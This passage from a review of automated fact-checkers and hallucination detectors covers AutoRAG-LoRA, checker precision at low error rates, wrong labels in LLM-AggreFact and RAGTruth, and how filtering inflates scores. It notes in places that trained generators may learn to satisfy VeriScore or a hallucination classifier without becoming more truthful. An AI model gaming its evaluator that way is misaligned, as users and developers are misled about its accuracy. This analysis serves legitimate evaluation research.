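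Chen, Kulikov and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have adapted to the quirks of VeriScore. They used different language models inside VeriScore for training and for the final test, which should expose habits that only one of those models wrongly accepts. But both versions split answers into claims and search for evidence in much the same way, and nobody checked the answers by hand. The 23-point gain in precision is therefore a gain in the share of claims that VeriScore accepts. Much of it is probably real, but only human checking could show how much.

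### AutoRAG-LoRA

Dwivedi and Mishra (2025), in *AutoRAG-LoRA*, propose to retune a generator whenever a detector finds a hallucination. Mistral-7B answers questions from retrieved documents, and a small classifier estimates the probability that the answer is hallucinated. If this exceeds 0.7, the system activates a rank-8 LoRA adapter and trains it with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + 0.4\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + 0.6\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$$

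$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual loss for predicting text. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ penalises the adapted model for moving away from a reference, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}}$ is lower when supported answers are close to the reference and hallucinated answers are far from it.

The reference model for the KL term is the same Mistral model with the adapter switched off, reading the same documents. This is a strange choice, because the system is supposed to fix that model's hallucinations. A new LoRA adapter normally has no effect, so the KL term starts at zero and can only hold the model near its original behaviour. The term may protect fluency, as it does for Obeso and colleagues' probes, but it doesn't indicate which answers are true.

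Dwivedi and Mishra report that the hallucination rate, the share of answers their classifier flags, fell from 35.4% with retrieval alone to 26.1% with ordinary LoRA training and 18.9% with the full system. The same classifier decides when to retrain the adapter, so the result shows that the generator learned to avoid being flagged. Some of the answers that are no longer flagged may be true, and others may be false in ways the classifier doesn't recognise.

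The test data makes this worse, because the only reported results are on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, which also helped to train the classifier and set the weights in the loss. Dwivedi and Mishra list FEVER and HotpotQA among their test sets but give no scores for them. They also report a divergence of 0.78 from the reference for Mistral with retrieval alone, which is hard to explain because it should be close to zero if the two models received the same prompt and documents.

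The closest thing to an independent test is a comparison of answers to 200 questions, reported under "human preference" although GPT-4 judged them. GPT-4 chose the full system's answer over the base model's in 54.5% of comparisons, which could easily be chance.

The proposal rests on reported measurements, but they don't show that the generator produces fewer false statements. The proposal also carries the risk that Masimov and colleagues found in correction. If the classifier were as unreliable as their checker, more than half of its alarms would be false, and each false alarm could trigger training meant to move the generator away from a correct answer. A bad update to the adapter can affect every answer the generator produces with it, whereas a bad rewrite affects only one.

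## How far the reported accuracy can be trusted

A system that corrects, deletes or trains on flagged text acts on every flag, right or wrong. Developers therefore need to know what share of the flags will be right. They can't work this out from a benchmark score alone, because the share also depends on how often the generator makes mistakes.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a checker catches 70% of false items and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If a share $\pi$ of all items is false, its precision is

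$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.7\,\pi}{0.7\,\pi + 0.1\,(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of items that are false | Right flags per 1,000 items | Wrong flags per 1,000 items | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4% | 31 | 96 | 24% |
| 5% | 35 | 95 | 27% |
| 20% | 140 | 80 | 64% |
| 51.2% | 358 | 49 | 88% |

The top and bottom rows use real hallucination rates. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, in the question-answering part of RAGTruth, GPT-4 hallucinated in 4.4% of its answers and Llama-2-7B in 51.2%. The same checker would look excellent on Llama's answers and poor on GPT-4's. Rates can be even lower in *RAGBench* (2024), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, where they range from about 1% to 20% across datasets. At 1%, only 7 of the checker's 106 flags would be right.

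Flags therefore become less reliable as generators improve, even if the checker stays the same. This checker would have to cut its false positive rate from 10% to 3.7% for half of its flags to be right when 5% of items are false. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation checkers, concludes that language models are worth using for this job only where false citations are common or a person reviews the flags.

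Low precision makes automatic correction dangerous, but a checker with low precision can still help a human reviewer. If 5% of items are false, someone who reads the 130 flagged items finds 35 of the 50 errors, while someone who reads 130 random items finds six or seven.

### Thirty claims in one text

If a checker wrongly flags 10% of true claims and its errors are independent, an entirely true text with 30 claims passes without a flag only $0.9^{30}$ of the time, or about 4%. For 90% of such texts to pass, the false positive rate per claim would have to be about 0.35%.

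If each claim has a 5% chance of being false, the checker raises about four flags per text, of which one is correct on average. It also misses at least one false claim in 36% of texts ($1-(1-0.05\times0.3)^{30}$).

The 4% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is probably false. If a search finds nothing about an obscure person, searches for other claims about that person will probably fail too. Errors would then cluster in some texts and leave others with none, so more than 4% of true texts would pass, although the average number of wrong flags per text would stay the same.

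*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers with human labels and measured how errors grow from claims to whole texts. On summaries of interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported sentences by up to 12.9 percentage points, depending on which model had written the summaries. It underestimated the share of summaries with at least one unsupported sentence by up to 29.8 points.

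Checkers with similar scores can flag different claims. GPT-4 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had average balanced accuracies of 76.2% and 77.4%, yet on 5 of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and rejected 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. Their balanced accuracy on this dataset is the same, but MiniCheck is better for catching errors and GPT-4 Turbo is better for avoiding false alarms.

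### What LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth contain

Most of the scores for small checkers come from LLM-AggreFact, which began as ten datasets. The table uses figures from *MiniCheck*. The last two columns give balanced accuracy for GPT-4 and the original MiniCheck with 770 million weights.

| Dataset | Source of the claims | Test claims | Unsupported | GPT-4 | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries | 558 | 10% | 66.7% | 69.9% |
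| AggreFact-XSum | News summaries | 558 | 49% | 76.5% | 74.3% |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 726 | 24% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 772 | 19% | 79.9% | 77.3% |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences | 358 | 69% | 80.4% | 72.2% |
| REVEAL | Steps in models' reasoning | 1,710 | 77% | 87.8% | 86.2% |
| ClaimVerify | AI search engines' answers | 1,088 | 27% | 67.6% | 74.6% |
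| FactCheck-GPT | Facts from models' answers | 1,566 | 76% | 79.9% | 74.7% |
| ExpertQA | Answers to specialists' questions | 3,702 | 20% | 59.2% | 59.0% |
| LFQA | Long answers to everyday questions | 1,911 | 41% | 83.1% | 85.2% |

Human annotators labelled every dataset, and the benchmark counts partly supported claims as unsupported. The headline score is an unweighted average, which hides a range of nearly 30 points between datasets. On ExpertQA, none of the eight large models tested in 2024 scored above 60%, so either its claims are unusually hard to check or its labels are unusually debatable.

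The developers later added RAGTruth as an eleventh dataset. Judging by the size of the enlarged test set, RAGTruth supplies more than half of the examples but counts for only one eleventh of the average.

The full RAGTruth collection has 2,965 prompts and 17,790 answers, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). The answers come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2. The tasks are answering questions, summarising, and turning structured data into prose. Hallucinations are much more common in the data task, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the task or the model that wrote the answer, instead of reading the evidence.

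Two people labelled each answer in the *RAGTruth* (2024) dataset. In a summary of the dataset, Greyling reports that they agreed on 91.8% of answers but on only 78.8% of the exact passages. *RAGTruth* concludes that no method it tested could reliably locate hallucinated passages.

### Wrong and disputed labels

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for bad labels in 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, most of them part of LLM-AggreFact. Four language models judged every example. When a model disagreed with the human label, three more model judges examined its reasoning. The researchers then reviewed by hand the 344 examples where the reasoning passed this check, and found 117 wrong labels, 159 ambiguous examples and only 68 cases where the model was clearly wrong.

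Many ambiguous examples depend on what the reader is expected to know. A document that mentions the Red Devils supports a claim about Manchester United only for a reader who knows the club's nickname. Other examples depend on rounding, which also caused FacTool to make an error about Jupiter's density.

Correcting the labels and dropping the ambiguous examples changed the models' ranking. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, although its macro-F1 rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 moved from third to second as its score rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

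The review probably favours general language models, because it could change a label only if the output of one of these models had contradicted it. Errors that only MiniCheck would have detected are still in the data. Seo and colleagues excluded the four models used to find the errors from the ranking, but similar models may contradict the same labels. The researchers also warn against applying their figure of 16% wrong or ambiguous labels to the full datasets. They had already removed about 42% of the examples because the claims were too unclear to verify, so the share could be higher in the original datasets.

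Most of the doubtful labels in this sample were "unsupported". The number of unsupported examples fell from 869 to 693, while supported ones rose slightly. In RAGTruth, annotators made the opposite mistake of overlooking hallucinations. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *RT4CHART* that a second round of annotation on 408 answers raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. They then reviewed all 2,675 answers in RAGTruth's test set themselves and found 1.68 times as many hallucination cases as the original labels recorded.

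Missing labels hide a checker's misses and make some of its correct flags count as false alarms. On the 408 relabelled answers, Vectara's commercial detector made no false alarms but caught only 27% of the hallucinated answers. Yu and colleagues' own checker, which compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the document and then with the whole document, caught 72%, and 85% of its flags were right. IBM's adapter and the prompted GPT-4 Turbo were scored on RAGTruth's original labels, so some of the many GPT-4 Turbo flags counted as false alarms may have been correct. The new labels may also be biased. For the larger set, a language model chose which answers to review, which could favour checkers built from language models.

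Even people with relevant expertise can miss errors. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, students and AI researchers marked errors in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and GPT-5 checked the same answers. Medical experts then ruled on 834 passages, nearly all of them disputed, and found errors in about 703. On average, the first readers had marked only 17% of those, while GPT-5 had flagged 75%.

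The experts saw comments describing the suspected errors before making their final decision, which may have influenced them. When two experts judged the same passage, they agreed 81% of the time. Two fact-checkers who looked up published evidence agreed only 67% of the time. An automated checker that matched one of these people perfectly would still seem to make many mistakes if it were scored against another person's judgments.

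### How data preparation can raise a score

Rao and colleagues used a large model to filter ThinknCheck's training data, which removed 21% of the examples. Seo and colleagues' findings suggest that many of those had bad labels. But the other removed examples were the ones that could have helped a small model outperform the large one.

Filtering test data this way raises the score directly. Suppose a large model judges 790 of 1,000 claims correctly, and a small checker is right on 90% of those and 35% of the rest. The small checker's accuracy on all 1,000 claims is 78%. If the developer drops the 210 claims the large model misjudged as unclear, the small checker's accuracy rises to 90% and the large model's to 100%. He et al. took some of this risk when they used GPT-4o to select the clearer HoVer claims for testing Veri-R1.

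Using a language model to label the test data has a similar effect. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built TRIVIA+, a set of answers about supplied documents, with several human labels for each sentence. They then replaced the human labels with a language model's, which were right 75% of the time. The measured F1 of a prompted detector rose from 0.69 to 0.93, because the detector made many of the same mistakes as the labeller. GPT-4 wrote the labels in *RAGBench*, so a high score there may partly reflect agreement with GPT-4. Obeso and colleagues' labels, which were made using search, carry the same risk.

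Planted errors also make a test too easy. Chen and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for Mistral-7B on each of three datasets. F1 was 0.996 on HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request, but only 0.67 on RAGTruth and 0.66 on TRIVIA+, where the errors are natural. *MiniCheck* excludes HaluEval from its benchmark because the errors are artificial.

The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of checker. SummaC-CV, an older checker, averaged 62.1% on LLM-AggreFact with a fixed threshold and 71.3% with a threshold tuned for each dataset. MiniCheck gained only 0.4 points from tuning. The tuning used separate validation examples, which is fair if users will also have labelled examples to tune on. Tuning on the test examples themselves is unfair, because the threshold then fits chance features of those examples. AggreFact-CNN has only about 56 unsupported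 test claims, so each extra one caught by chance adds almost a point to balanced accuracy.

A checker can also learn patterns peculiar to a dataset when its training and test claims come from the same source. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification* (2026), a small model trained on SciFact scored 100 on claims without enough evidence but only 76 on refuted ones. That gap is too large to come from reading the evidence alone, so something in how the insufficient-evidence examples were built probably gave the label away. ThinknCheck's high score on LLM-AggreFact may have a similar cause.

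### New kinds of text and newer generators

Documents are often longer in use than in testing. On TRIVIA+, the F1 of the LoRA-tuned Mistral fell from 0.73 for documents under 1,000 characters to 0.50 for those over 5,000 characters (only two or three pages). The F1 of a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less, from 0.71 to 0.62.

Accuracy also depends on how closely a claim's wording matches the document. Godbole and Jia found that checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in summaries and long answers when the claims copied most of their wording from the document. The checkers also rejected many supported claims that used different words. This is the word-overlap shortcut seen in the ThinknCheck experiments, and it appeared here in five other checkers. A generator that paraphrases well could therefore trigger more false alarms than one that copies.

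There is little evidence of how accurate these systems are in languages other than English. MiniCheck's training data is entirely in English, and its developers couldn't test it in other languages because they knew of no suitable set of human-labelled model output. Le and colleagues' adapter for claims about numbers did worse in Spanish than in English, but a language model didn't write those claims.

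The generators in these benchmarks are also old. RAGTruth's answers date from 2023, and *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) warns that newer models may make subtler errors than older benchmarks contain. Vectara replaced its original hallucination leaderboard after so many models scored near the top that it could no longer distinguish them. Rarer errors make a checker's flags less reliable, and so do subtler ones, because the checker catches fewer of them. If only 2% of items are false and recall falls from 70% to 50%, just 9% of the flags from the checker described at the start of this section are correct.

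A high score on an old benchmark may show only that the model remembers the claims and labels, which can end up in its training data once the benchmark is public. Xu, Jin and colleagues try to avoid this in *LiveFact* with a test that they keep updating. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a public benchmark based on the charity's daily questions to chatbots, which can also show whether an answer changes from one day to the next.

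### Leading models in recent tests

Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an AI-written summary of Google's FACTS Leaderboard, reports that the best models got about a third of facts wrong and that search tools helped. But even with its own search, GPT-5.4 averaged only 56% on the datasets that OpenFC hadn't trained on.

Rankings change from test to test. In January 2026, *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* reported that OpenAI's o3 was right on 65% of claims that require several facts, Claude Opus 4 on 44% and Claude Sonnet 4 on 35%. In Seo and colleagues' earlier ranking, the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first, ahead of o1. The later test used harder claims, but differences in prompts and labels may explain part of the reversal. Newer models have since replaced all of these.

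The models also disagree with one another. Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study by a fact-checking company, had five leading models rate 1,000 claims from its users on a five-step scale from true to false. The models disagreed on 63% of the claims. Some of these disagreements may be small, but when two ratings differ, at least one is wrong.

### Small checkers against large ones

In 2024, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* ranked the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck first, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large 2. The large models were given only an instruction, with no examples. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, eleven of the twelve large models improved. The table gives macro-F1 on their corrected data. HoVer and CoverBench contain claims that take several steps to check.

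| Checker | LLM-AggreFact datasets | SciFact | HoVer | CoverBench | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, with examples | 85.4 | 93.2 | 85.3 | 75.1 | 88.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, with examples | 81.0 | 93.2 | 79.0 | 71.3 | 84.8 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 82.0 | 89.8 | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| ClearCheck 8B | 81.1 | 87.5 | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |

MiniCheck comes close to o1 on simple claims but falls well behind on complicated ones. ClearCheck, Seo and colleagues' own small model, closed part of that gap by training on 25,200 synthetic claims that each combine facts from several documents.

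A small model trained on data from the right field can outperform a large one. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Mistral-7B trained with QLoRA on 1,008 SciFact examples had a macro-F1 of 88.4, compared with 85.6 for GPT-4o and 77.9 for GPT-5, though the lead over GPT-4o could be chance. On HealthVer, a set of health claims, Mistral scored 65.2 after the same amount of training, compared with 53.2 for GPT-4o and 42.4 for GPT-5.

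GPT-5 may have scored so far below an older model on medical evidence because it required stronger proof than the annotators did. Its score for supported HealthVer claims was just 15.9, and it would be surprising if it understood the evidence that much worse than the older model. A fine-tuned model learns the annotators' standard from its training examples. This is an advantage if the user shares that standard, but it doesn't mean the model understands the evidence better.

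Checking the roughly 13,000 claims in the original LLM-AggreFact test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with the 770-million-weight MiniCheck. But a cheaper judge doesn't lower the cost of searching. *VEX-Bench* (2026) estimates that GPT-5.4 could write a misinformation article for 1.2 cents, while a search agent needed 16.9 cents to check it. Web searches accounted for 10.5 cents of that, so even with a free judge, checking would have cost more than eight times as much as writing. Using a free search engine, as FactSearch does, would save more than using a smaller model.

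Some checks need no language model. *HALLMARK* reports that a rule-based program that looks up citations did about as well as language models that used it as a tool, at a small fraction of the cost.

Among current models, paying more still improves accuracy. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested models on 2,586 criteria for whether an AI agent had done its work properly, which is a different task from checking facts in text. GPT-5.6 Luna made 131 mistakes and cost $7.80. GPT-5.6 Sol made about half as many, 65, but cost $298, about 38 times as much.

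A developer could run a cheap checker on everything and an expensive one only on what the first flags. The gain depends on how much the two checkers' mistakes overlap. If the expensive model confirmed 82% of the correct flags and 48% of the wrong ones, as GPT-5.4 did for Masimov and colleagues, the 35 correct and 95 wrong flags in the 5% example would fall to about 29 and 46. Precision would rise from 27% to 39%, but the 15 errors that the cheap checker missed would never reach the second model.
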